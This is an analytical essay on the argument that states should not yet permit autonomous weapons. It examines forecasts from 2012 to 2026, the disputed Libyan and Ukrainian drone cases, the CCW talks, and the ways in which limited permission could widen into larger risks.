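# Unforeseeable technological change and the argument against permitting autonomous weapons now

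## Autonomous weapons and the argument for not permitting them yet

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person decides to switch it on, and usually where and for how long. Its sensors then measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and the system attacks when the readings match a stored profile of a type of target. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, the user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular person or object will set off the attack, or exactly when and where. The ICRC bases its legal analysis on these limits to the user's control and knowledge.

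Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. One argument for prohibiting them is that nobody can predict how the technology will develop, so a permission that looks harmless today may lead to weapons that are more dangerous and harder to control.

### Two weapons under one definition

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects warships against missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, then assess whether it has destroyed them. It usually targets objects, and the crew can call off an attack. The current version has an extra sensor that also lets it engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones.

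One kind of autonomous weapon is a drone that flies over an area, searches for people and attacks the ones it finds. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, a June 2026 report for the Swiss news site Watson, describes a test two years earlier in which a Ukrainian unit used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence pick the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

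The gun and the drones all fit the definition. So do landmines, anti-radiation missiles and other weapons that armies have had for decades, as the philosophers Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). They call this broad definition the "standard view" and note that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all use versions of it. Britain's defence ministry once used a narrower definition, reserving the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say it had no such weapons.

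The choice of definition matters for anyone who says "not yet". Under the British definition, there were no autonomous weapons to permit. On the standard view, weapons such as the Phalanx have been permitted for decades, so it is too late to say "not yet" about them. The argument makes most sense when it is about the autonomous weapons that armies have only begun to use. The ICRC says that in the older practice most autonomous weapon systems attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, almost always with an operator watching, and that armies are now loosening those limits.

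### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires those who plan an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether new weapons are legal, a process called a weapons review.

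The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and decides by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and instead gave the Group two more years to draft a text, binding or not.

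No treaty permits or forbids autonomous weapons as a class. A government can permit them by leaving them to the general law or by agreeing to rules that allow some uses under conditions. Supporters of an early ban (one adopted before a weapon is in wide use, which campaigners call a preemptive ban) reject both options.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the reasoning looks like this:

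1. Nobody can predict how autonomous weapons will develop. (See "What cannot be foreseen, and how past forecasts have fared".)
2. Some of the possible developments are far worse than today's weapons. (See the same section.)
3. Permitting autonomous weapons now makes those developments more likely. (See "How limited permission now could lead to larger risks later".)
4. The weapons will be harder to control later than they are now. (See the same section, and "Past attempts to ban weapons before they were used".)
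5. When a possible harm is this serious and control is slipping away, one should act before there is proof. (See "Rules for deciding when the odds are unknown" and "The objection that uncertainty is also a reason not to ban".)

Therefore, states should not permit autonomous weapons now. (See "How to write a rule for technology nobody can foresee" for whether anyone can put this conclusion into a treaty.)

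Premise 1 alone gives little support for refusing permission, since an unpredictable technology may also turn out better than expected. If premise 3 were false, refusing permission would achieve nothing, because the dangerous weapons would be just as likely without permission. If premise 4 were false, governments could wait, see which weapons turn out badly and ban those. Premise 5 is a rule for making decisions, so evidence about weapons cannot establish it.

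Premises 1 and 3 seem to conflict. If nobody can predict where the technology is going, it is unclear how anyone can know that permission makes the worst outcomes more likely. A supporter's best answer is that premise 1 is about engineering, while premises 3 and 4 are about armies, budgets and rivalries, and there is a long record of what happens to these once a weapon is in the arsenal. This answer works only if the record shows a pattern.

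Premise 1 concerns technological unforeseeability, which means not knowing what weapons will exist later, or when. This also differs from the more familiar complaint about system unpredictability, which means not knowing how a given weapon will behave in a given situation. For example, a swarm of drones that react to one another may surprise the commander who launched it, and a weapon that keeps learning after launch may change its behaviour during the attack. Testing and weapons reviews can in principle catch such problems before an army fields the weapon, and the ICRC wants to prohibit any system whose effects its user cannot predict. Reviews cannot resolve technological unforeseeability, because no reviewer can examine a weapon that nobody has designed yet.

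### Where campaigners and officials state it

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) set out the case for acting early in detail in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a memorandum to CCW delegates. They define fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and fire on targets without meaningful human intervention, including weapons with a supervisor who has no real chance to step in. In 2013 they could write that such weapons did not yet exist.

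The memorandum rests on the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before it is proved. It takes a fairly modest version from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment and applies its three conditions to weapons:

- There must be a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Human Rights Watch and IHRC say the threat to civilians is both, because nobody is likely to get rid of the technology once armies have it.
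- Scientific certainty must be lacking. Defenders of the weapons said there was no proof that engineers could not solve the problems. The reply was that there was no proof that they could.
- There must be a cost-effective measure. Negotiating and running a treaty costs little next to the harm it might prevent, they argue, and a ban is cheaper to monitor than a set of regulations.

The second condition is narrower than premise 1. The doubt in the memorandum is mostly about whether engineers can build a machine that tells fighters from civilians and weighs civilian harm against military gain. This is one known problem, and it doesn't cover weapons nobody has thought of yet.

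The third condition is the weakest. It includes the costs of diplomacy and monitoring but leaves out what soldiers and civilians would lose if autonomous weapons turned out to be more accurate than people. Human Rights Watch and IHRC mention that possibility elsewhere in the memorandum and judge that the loss of human control outweighs it, but that moral judgement does not follow from the cost-effectiveness test.

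Premises 3 and 4 are argued in more detail. States find it hard to give up a technology after investing heavily in it, especially if their competitors are deploying it. If one country acquires autonomous weapons, others may feel they have to follow, and each can claim military necessity because its enemy has them. The weapons can then spread to repressive governments and armed groups. The memorandum adds a reason that doesn't depend on any view of the distant future, which is that developers would learn from mistakes and civilians would suffer the consequences of some of them.

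Premise 1 appears most plainly a year later. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (*Ethik und Militär*, 2014), Stephen Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch, conceded that there is no way of predicting what technology might produce many years from now. He called "wait and see" irresponsible and put the burden of proof on whoever develops the weapon. In the same passage, he also gave reasons to doubt that machines would ever comply with international humanitarian law. This doubt is compatible with his concession, since an unlikely thing may still happen, but either could be wrong without the other being wrong. If machines became good at recognising civilians, his doubt would prove wrong, but his claim that future technology is unpredictable would survive. It might even look stronger, because the experts would have been surprised again.

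Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), again written with the Harvard clinic, responds to 16 objections to a ban. One is that a ban is premature because research on machine decision-making is young and might yet make targeting more precise and spare civilians. Human Rights Watch answers with the same three conditions and a warning that it may soon be too late to change course. Another objection is that informal norms should be left to develop first. Human Rights Watch replies that by the time they had, armies would likely have deployed the weapons, and "it would probably already be too late to control them". It gives a reason to expect this, which is that states are reluctant to give up weapons they own, but it doesn't estimate how likely this outcome is or when it would be too late.

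Human Rights Watch also rejects the idea of allowing the weapons only where they would be lawful, such as against an isolated target in a desert. Defenders of cluster munitions used the same example, and armies then used those munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch is not reassured by weapons reviews either. In 2016 it knew of fewer than 30 states with a review process, and of no state that had stopped a weapon because it failed a review.

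For premise 2, the report cites an open letter signed by more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics. They expected an arms race to end in cheap, mass-produced autonomous weapons, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and called this endpoint obvious. Such a confident prediction is strange support for an argument based on how little we can foresee. But the letter does show that someone can fear a particular bad outcome without claiming to know everything else about the future.

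By 2026 officials were also making the claim about timing that campaigners had made. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, quotes Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, warning in March that waiting risked being too late: "We will be overtaken by technological developments." That month the ICRC wrote that patterns in the development and use of the weapons "may become difficult to reverse". In August UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Spoljaric urged states to set limits before the weapons "proliferated beyond control".

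None of these 2026 warnings includes a call to ban all autonomous weapon systems. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The talks that in den Bosch chaired were about a similar mix of prohibitions and restrictions, known as the two-tier approach. So someone can accept that control gets harder with time and still favour limited permission now, if they reject premise 3 and believe the limits will hold.

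### Objections that need no forecast

One of the best-known objections to autonomous weapons is that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine, which cannot grasp what a life is worth, violates human dignity. Human Rights Watch says that no technological improvement can solve this problem.

The other objection is the accountability gap. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully. The commander did not order that attack and may have had no way to foresee it. The programmer did not intend it, and a court cannot punish a machine. Civil claims often fail too, because some countries give their government and its military contractors broad immunity. The commander escapes blame partly because the weapon behaved unexpectedly, so this objection draws on system unpredictability, but it does not require any claim about what weapons will exist in twenty years.

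We can separate these objections from the five premises by supposing a perfectly reliable forecast that autonomous weapons will always spare civilians better than soldiers do, will never spread to armed groups and will remain easy to control. The argument from unforeseeability would then fail. But someone who objects on grounds of dignity would not need to change their mind, and the victims of the rare unlawful strike might still find nobody to hold responsible.

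Worries about whether autonomous weapons can distinguish fighters from civilians depend on a forecast of what machines will be able to do. Campaigners often present these worries together with objections about dignity and accountability, which do not depend on such a forecast.

### "Never" and "not now"

The five premises rule out autonomous weapons only for now, unlike the objection from dignity, which would rule them out permanently. The premises depend on what people do not know, and people may learn. They naturally support a moratorium, a halt that lasts until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, made a similar recommendation in 2013, calling for national moratoria until international discussions could take place.

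Campaigners have tended to support both a permanent ban and a moratorium. Goose wrote that fully autonomous weapons should never come into existence, and offered national moratoria as a fallback for countries not ready for a ban. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue from scientific uncertainty to an absolute ban, under which using the weapons would "never under any circumstances" be lawful. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify an absolute ban. They also need to add the moral objection, argue that the uncertainty will never be resolved, or show that states could lift an unnecessary ban more easily than they could impose a late one.

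The last of these is the most interesting for someone who relies only on the five premises, because it would let a treaty of unlimited duration work as a "not now" ban. They would also have to say what evidence would be enough to lift the ban and who would judge it.

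## What cannot be foreseen, and how past forecasts have fared

"Nobody can predict how autonomous weapons will develop" sounds like one claim, but people who make it may be unsure about quite different things. The legal scholars Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, separate three:

- **Conceptual uncertainty:** People do not agree on what "autonomy" in a weapon is.
- **Temporal uncertainty:** Nobody knows when the weapons will arrive, or by what path armies will hand functions over to machines.
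- **Behavioural uncertainty:** Nobody knows how robots and computer systems will act in messy, fast-changing surroundings.

Conceptual uncertainty is about what terms mean, not about the future. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos found that military experts, computer scientists and humanitarian lawyers at one CCW expert meeting were using substantially different definitions. They think negotiating positions explain some of the disagreement. An agreed definition would settle this uncertainty, but waiting for the technology to develop won't.

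The broad definition of an autonomous weapon system makes forecasts hard to score. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle an area for up to nine hours, scanning for air-defence radar, and dive onto any it finds. It meets the broad definition, so anyone who predicted in 2012 that the first autonomous weapon was decades away was already wrong. The forecast only makes sense for a narrower class of weapons, roughly those that use artificial intelligence to recognise people and vehicles.

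### What testing can find

Behavioural uncertainty is what the first section called system unpredictability. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints a 2021 article in which the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn compares the Harpy, which targets radars, with a drone that uses a camera to look for soldiers. The Harpy would ignore a child walking down a street because the child isn't carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Kallenborn cites a study in which changing a single pixel changed what such software recognised.

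Before any army uses the drone, engineers can show its software thousands of pictures of children in different light and clothing, count the mistakes, and then retrain the software or restrict where the drone may operate.

Testing makes autonomous weapons less unpredictable, but it won't find every fault. A 2016 report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, lists causes of failure that are hard to reproduce on a test range, including hacking, decoys, surroundings that change after launch, and opposing systems that trigger each other. It argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a fault in one part passes straight to the next. Its examples include Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles. It also argues that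 a human supervisor may not be enough, because aerospace research shows that operators of highly automated machines can lose track of what the machine is doing.

Temporal uncertainty corresponds to technological unforeseeability, and testing does not reduce it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who started Petcube, a company that sold a million cameras that let people watch their pets from work and fling treats to them. He turned to weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and his firms are now among the top producers of AI-powered drones in Ukraine. He describes the new products as cameras that fling explosives. No one could have foreseen this by testing every weapon and pet camera in the world in 2012, because it depended on a war and on Azhnyuk's decision to change his business.

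Bhuta and Pantazopoulos suggest that states could take principles from international environmental law into account in their weapons reviews. This might help reviewers catch dangerous behaviour, but they would still need a weapon to examine.

### What people expected between 2012 and 2016

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) announced the first major report on fully autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation, and wrote that the weapons "do not yet exist". The announcement, which also appears in Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*, said that many experts predicted full autonomy in 20 to 30 years and that some expected it sooner. The campaign coalition's summary, Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity* (2012), says instead that some experts predicted the weapons could be developed "within" 20 to 30 years. A weapon that appeared after ten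 years would fit the second wording but would make the first look much too slow. In both versions the campaigners were reporting other people's estimates.

The US government adopted its first public policy on the weapons in the same month. According to Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the policy generally prohibited their use for five to ten years, with some loopholes.

In July 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics released an open letter on autonomous weapons. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* quotes its claim that deploying them was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". More than 50 Google engineers and researchers had signed, along with Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. These people knew the software well, and their estimate was far shorter than the one campaigners had reported three years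 earlier.

The *Popular Science* article also retracts one of its author's forecasts and makes another. He had previously argued that a ban was a waste of effort because no one in the military would want a weapon that one line of bad code could turn on its own side. He now called this embarrassingly wrong. He predicted instead that a ban was inevitable and that autonomous weapons were "a doomed technology", but eleven years later there is no ban.

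In *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professor Anderson (2016) asked why states were discussing a treaty on weapons that were "thus far merely hypothetical" while cyber-weapons, which armies already had and used, attracted no such interest. Systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the guns that protect warships must react faster than a person can, so the operator may have little real power to intervene, and Anderson accepted that some of them were "fully autonomous" in practice. He applied "hypothetical" only to newer systems, in which artificial intelligence selects targets without supervision. UNIDIR wrote in the same year that "few, if any" deployed weapons were autonomous in any general way.

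Officials could make similar statements by choosing their definition, as Britain's defence ministry did. Its claim to have no autonomous weapons described only the present and did not indicate how soon machines too simple to meet the British definition would be choosing targets.

### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case is disputed. The final report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, describes an offensive that began on 27 March 2020, in which forces of the Tripoli government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely operated combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets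 without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

This passage describes what the weapons could do. It doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 chose a target by itself, and the "or" makes it unclear which weapons hit whom. It also doesn't report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The article that Rešlová reprints says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the panel's own text those words directly follow a mention of the Pantsir air-defence systems and seem to refer to those systems.

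The other evidence conflicts. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Turkish military sources confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used several times in Libya but denied that anyone had let artificial intelligence select and hit targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone could strike autonomously at all, although STM's own marketing had advertised onboard machine learning for use against targets such as vehicles and people. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought the drone could be used that way but that nobody outside knew whether it had been. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to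 attribute casualties to any one weapon.

There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it is unproven, and may stay unproven, that it attacked anyone autonomously. Kallenborn notes that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell when autonomous weapons have appeared, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait until then to decide what to do.

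### Ukraine

Most of the artificial intelligence in Ukraine's attack drones only steers the drone to a target that a pilot has chosen. NPR watched a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by Azhnyuk's company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew the drone by hand and picked out an old car on a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the onboard computer flew the drone to the car, correcting its course as the car moved. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, which makes the drone hard to stop by jamming its radio link.

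Dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone. It isn't an autonomous weapon system when used this way, because a person chooses the target. The technique isn't very advanced either, and the Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking in an ordinary good camera.

Several assessments from 2025 and 2026 agree that autonomy was still partial. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that artificial intelligence was improving particular functions, such as recognising targets and navigating the last stretch, but not making whole systems autonomous. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, takes the view stated in its title. In September 2026 the news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that the technology still could not fully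 replace the operator.

However, the missing step was small. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. The interviewees said that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a pilot, but that each ability was available separately. But one developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides already had the full capability and rarely used it.

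Two reports describe drones that did take this step. The first concerns the Ukrainian test from about 2024 mentioned in the first section. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) gives more detail, based on an account by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. Quadcopters flew to the front line on a programmed route and then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and Kokhanovskyi's side concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Nobody reported seeing the attack, and Kokhanovskyi has a commercial interest in drones. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

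The second is the Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The coverage does not dispute that three civilians died. The claim that software chose the final target comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. It is better supported than Kokhanovskyi's account because there is an object to inspect. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer with object-recognition code that was unencrypted and still readable. But the investigators belong to a country at war with Russia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) both relay the same *New York Times* article, so the number of outlets carrying the story should add little confidence.

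Drones able to strike independently have been deployed in select instances but not widely, according to activists cited in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Activists have no obvious reason to understate how widely these drones are used.

### The forecasts against the record

Some entries in this table are statements about the present. They are included because people used them to judge how urgent the matter was.

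| Forecast or statement | Date | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts predict full autonomy in 20 to 30 years, some sooner (Human Rights Watch) | 2012 | Too slow if either Ukrainian account is right. The main estimate pointed to 2032–2042. |
| Deployment is feasible "within years, not decades" (open letter, quoted in Popular Science) | 2015 | About right. The reported Ukrainian test came some nine years later. |
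| Autonomous weapons will become cheap and widespread (same letter) | 2015 | Right about cost. Widespread use has not happened yet. |
| A ban is inevitable (Popular Science) | 2015 | No ban. |
| The weapons are "merely hypothetical" (Anderson) | 2016 | Defensible for the AI-driven kind when he wrote it. Out of date within about eight years if the test took place as described. |
| "Few, if any" are deployed (UNIDIR) | 2016 | Depends on the definition. The Harpy was decades old. |
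| Britain has no autonomous weapons (defence ministry) | 2010s | True only under a definition that hardly any machine could meet. |
| Armies want to use the weapons on more kinds of target, in cities and with less supervision (ICRC, in Rešlová) | 2021 | The Zaporizhzhia attack fits, if the investigators are right. |
| AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year (President Zelenskyy, quoted by NPR) | 2026 | Not yet due. |

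Past forecasts have a mixed record, with errors in both directions. Experts in 2012 mostly expected the weapons to arrive later than they did, while anyone who read the 2015 letter as a warning of imminent mass use expected them too early. These errors give some support to premise 1. But the people closest to the software made the better estimate, as we would expect if the subject were difficult but not impossible to forecast.

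The table has an obvious weakness. It contains only a few forecasts, and they are the ones people remember.

### What the forecasters missed

People were wrong about the date, and they were also poor at guessing who would use the weapons first. In 2012 Human Rights Watch named the United States as the leader in developing the technology, followed by China, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. This was a list of current developers and not a prediction, but the two earliest reported cases involve drones from Turkey and Ukraine, which are not on it.

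The type of weapon surprised anyone who had pictured a humanoid soldier or a warship's gun. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue that people who don't know what a technology can do fill the gap with imagination, including science fiction, and that armed forces even use fiction as a planning method. Their own book shows how hard it is to keep up. In 2025, about a year after the reported Ukrainian test, it described weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". That standard is stricter than the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so the description is compatible with the reported test, but a reader could easily have concluded that nothing had happened yet.

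The 2015 letter was most accurate about cost. It predicted that the weapons would be cheap and easy to use, and those in the reported cases are small drones.

Forecasters' most important miss may be the technology's civilian origin, because it affects who can build the weapons. In a 2012 announcement, Human Rights Watch looked for the precursors of autonomous weapons in "high-tech militaries". In 2015 the political scientist Heather Roff was building a database of partly automated weapons, starting with those of the five countries that export and import the most arms. This was a sensible place to start, but it would not have led her to civilian companies such as a maker of pet cameras. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine trained publicly available AI models on classified battlefield data.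 The Nvidia computer in the Russian drone was also a commercial product.

General-purpose AI models may be the next development of this kind. They can do many tasks because they have learned from a very broad range of material, and they have begun to control robots. None of the forecasts from 2012 to 2016 described above mentions a machine that could steer a body it wasn't built for. It is unclear whether this will matter for weapons. Azhnyuk stresses that the software in his drones is very different from models like Claude that run in data centres. A large model needs more computing power than a cheap drone carries, and a radio link to a data centre can be jammed.

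### How much uncertainty the argument needs

Forecasters did badly on details and much better on direction. In 2012 Human Rights Watch saw a "push toward greater autonomy". In 2021 the ICRC expected armies to want autonomous weapons for more targets, larger areas and longer periods, with less supervision. Events since then have mostly gone that way. This success is only modest evidence of foresight, since a forecast of more autonomy at some point can hardly fail, but it is enough to show that we are not completely ignorant of where the technology is heading.

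The argument would fail if we knew nothing about future weapons. Premise 2 holds that some possible developments are far worse than today's weapons, and believing this requires some knowledge of what is possible. The dangers people describe are fairly specific. Drones that anyone can afford could reach people who would use them for massacres. In 2015, Roff raised the danger that armies could pass off the killing of bystanders as a glitch, so that nobody would have committed a war crime because nobody intended one. UNIDIR worries about a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other faster than people can stop them. None of these has happened on a large scale, so premise 2 is a judgement about what could happen. It is plausible because each danger extends something that already exists, such as cheap drones or weapons that react faster than people.

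But if we can describe a danger and say roughly how it would come about, we can make an ordinary risk argument against the weapon. We ask how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, how much a prohibition would reduce it and what we would lose by prohibiting the weapon. The answers will be rough, as they are for most decisions about defence. Someone worried about cheap drones in the hands of armed groups doesn't need to claim that the future is unknowable. That claim could even weaken their case, because a critic can reply that in an unknowable future the drones might never spread.

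Premise 1 should therefore be that people can often see the direction in which autonomous weapons are developing, but not when they will arrive, who will use them first or where the technology will come from. This is weaker than "nobody can predict how autonomous weapons will develop", but it fits the record. It adds two points to an ordinary risk argument. First, governments can't plan to act just before the dangerous weapons arrive, because estimates of the date have been wrong by a decade or more and the arrival may be hard to detect. Second, there may be dangers that nobody has identified. This is true of every technology, including ones that almost nobody wants to ban, so it can't justify refusing permission unless something about weapons makes a mistake unusually hard to undo.

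## How limited permission now could lead to larger risks later

Limited permission would let armies use some autonomous weapons under certain conditions, such as only against incoming missiles or in places without civilians. People who oppose even this often accept that the first permitted uses might do little harm. But they expect that the conditions will loosen (premise 3), that some later weapons will be far more dangerous (premise 2), and that governments will by then barely be able to stop those weapons (premise 4).

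Limited permission now could lead to larger risks later in at least five ways. For each, we need to ask whether the permission causes the damage or armies would cause it even without permission.

### From the desert to the city

Besides striking an isolated target in a desert, Human Rights Watch lists other narrow uses that defenders of autonomous weapons have proposed: hunting with robotic submarines, intercepting rockets, and destroying mobile launchers that carry nuclear missiles. It responds to all of them by citing the history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and which armies also used outside deserts.

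An army could buy an autonomous weapon for a use that everyone finds acceptable. If a war then starts somewhere else, commanders may use the weapon there because they already have it, and each use makes the next one easier to defend.

The comparison with cluster munitions is weak because no rule had ever confined them to deserts. The desert was an example in a debate about whether the weapon could ever be lawful. The case therefore shows that a hypothetical lawful use does not restrain anyone, but it is much weaker evidence about written limits, especially those built into the hardware, such as a sensor that can detect only radar signals.

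Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, are a closer comparison. Until about 2015 the main one in service was Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are now at least 24 models in 16 countries, and that their targets have grown from radars to include armoured vehicles and individual people. It adds that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the software can do and whether anyone has used it without human oversight. The count is therefore better evidence of which weapons companies offer than of how armies use them.

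This is the widening that opponents of permission fear. But it happened while states left these weapons to the general law, with no agreed limit on what they could target. The widening is good evidence against leaving the weapons to the general law, but weak evidence about a treaty that allows some uses and forbids others, because nobody has tried one.

### Practice that lowers the standard of human control

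A weapon can also become normal without anyone deciding that it should. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) defines norms as standards of appropriate behaviour. Fundamental norms concern what is morally right, and scholars usually trace them to public debate. Procedural norms concern practical matters such as efficiency, and they grow out of the way armies develop, test and use weapons. Bode and Huelss argue that procedural norms can change fundamental ones.

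Suppose soldiers have spent years approving a machine's targets within seconds because the job leaves no more time. If diplomats then agree that weapons must remain under "human control", many officials may by then take the phrase to mean a few seconds' approval.

Bode's later work looks at air defence, where such systems already exist. Ruigrok's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), written for the European Research Council, which funds Bode's project, describes systems that show a supervisor a target to approve or reject. The supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds to decide. Bode says this is hardly enough to check the target independently, so the person becomes "a passive supervisor rather than an active controller".

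In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the classification.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues see the same drift in the phrase "human-in-the-loop", which used to suggest a person controlling a weapon remotely but can now describe someone who presses a button with little understanding of what the machine is doing or why.

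It is hard, however, to prove that the standard has fallen. Air-defence crews never had long to decide, because missiles arrive quickly. Much of the evidence is secret, so Bode's team has to rely on brochures, press releases and informal conversations with officials. There is also a trend in the other direction, as many states have, according to Bode, become very invested in spelling out what human control requires, from design through to use.

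Even if Bode and Huelss are right, it doesn't follow that states should refuse all permission. Practice most easily becomes the standard when no written standard exists. A treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons and strictly defined human control might stop the drift as effectively as a ban. Bode hopes for binding law and for changes to military training, doctrine and industry standards.

### Software that turns one weapon into another

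Ukraine's drones show how short the step from a permitted weapon to a forbidden one could be. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by a pilot already carries a camera, a computer and an explosive. An engineer could turn it into an autonomous weapon only by adding software that chooses the target. An army could buy thousands of these drones for the permitted use and later make them autonomous with a software update.

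Inspectors would see the same drone before and after. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe an earlier case of lookalike weapons in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned Russia's SS-20 but not its SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI systems have no comparable test, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

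Permitting autonomous weapons does not create the risk that a software update will make a piloted drone autonomous. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave the piloted drone legal, and a government that had signed the ban could still install the update in secret.

A ban would make violations easier to prove. If every use of target-selecting software were illegal, inspectors who found it on a weapon would have strong evidence of a violation. Under a limited permission, they would also have to show that the army had used it in the wrong place or against the wrong kind of target.

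### Rivals, smaller states and armed groups

Human Rights Watch expects rivals to copy the first army that adopts autonomous weapons. It also warns that states in a hurry may field weapons with untested or outdated features, which would make serious errors more likely.

Military plans show signs of a race to automate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China and Russia set 2028 to 2030 as the start of major automation of their forces. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of uncrewed craft within 18 to 24 months. But these plans don't show that permitting autonomous weapons causes a race, because armies have other reasons to automate. In Ukraine, radio jamming is one of the strongest.

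Autonomous weapons may also spread to armed groups regardless of what governments permit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer that nobody developed them, but they call global availability inevitable and consider attempts to restrict AI hardware and software futile. If they are right, refusing permission won't stop a determined group with commercial drones and some programming skill from getting autonomous weapons.

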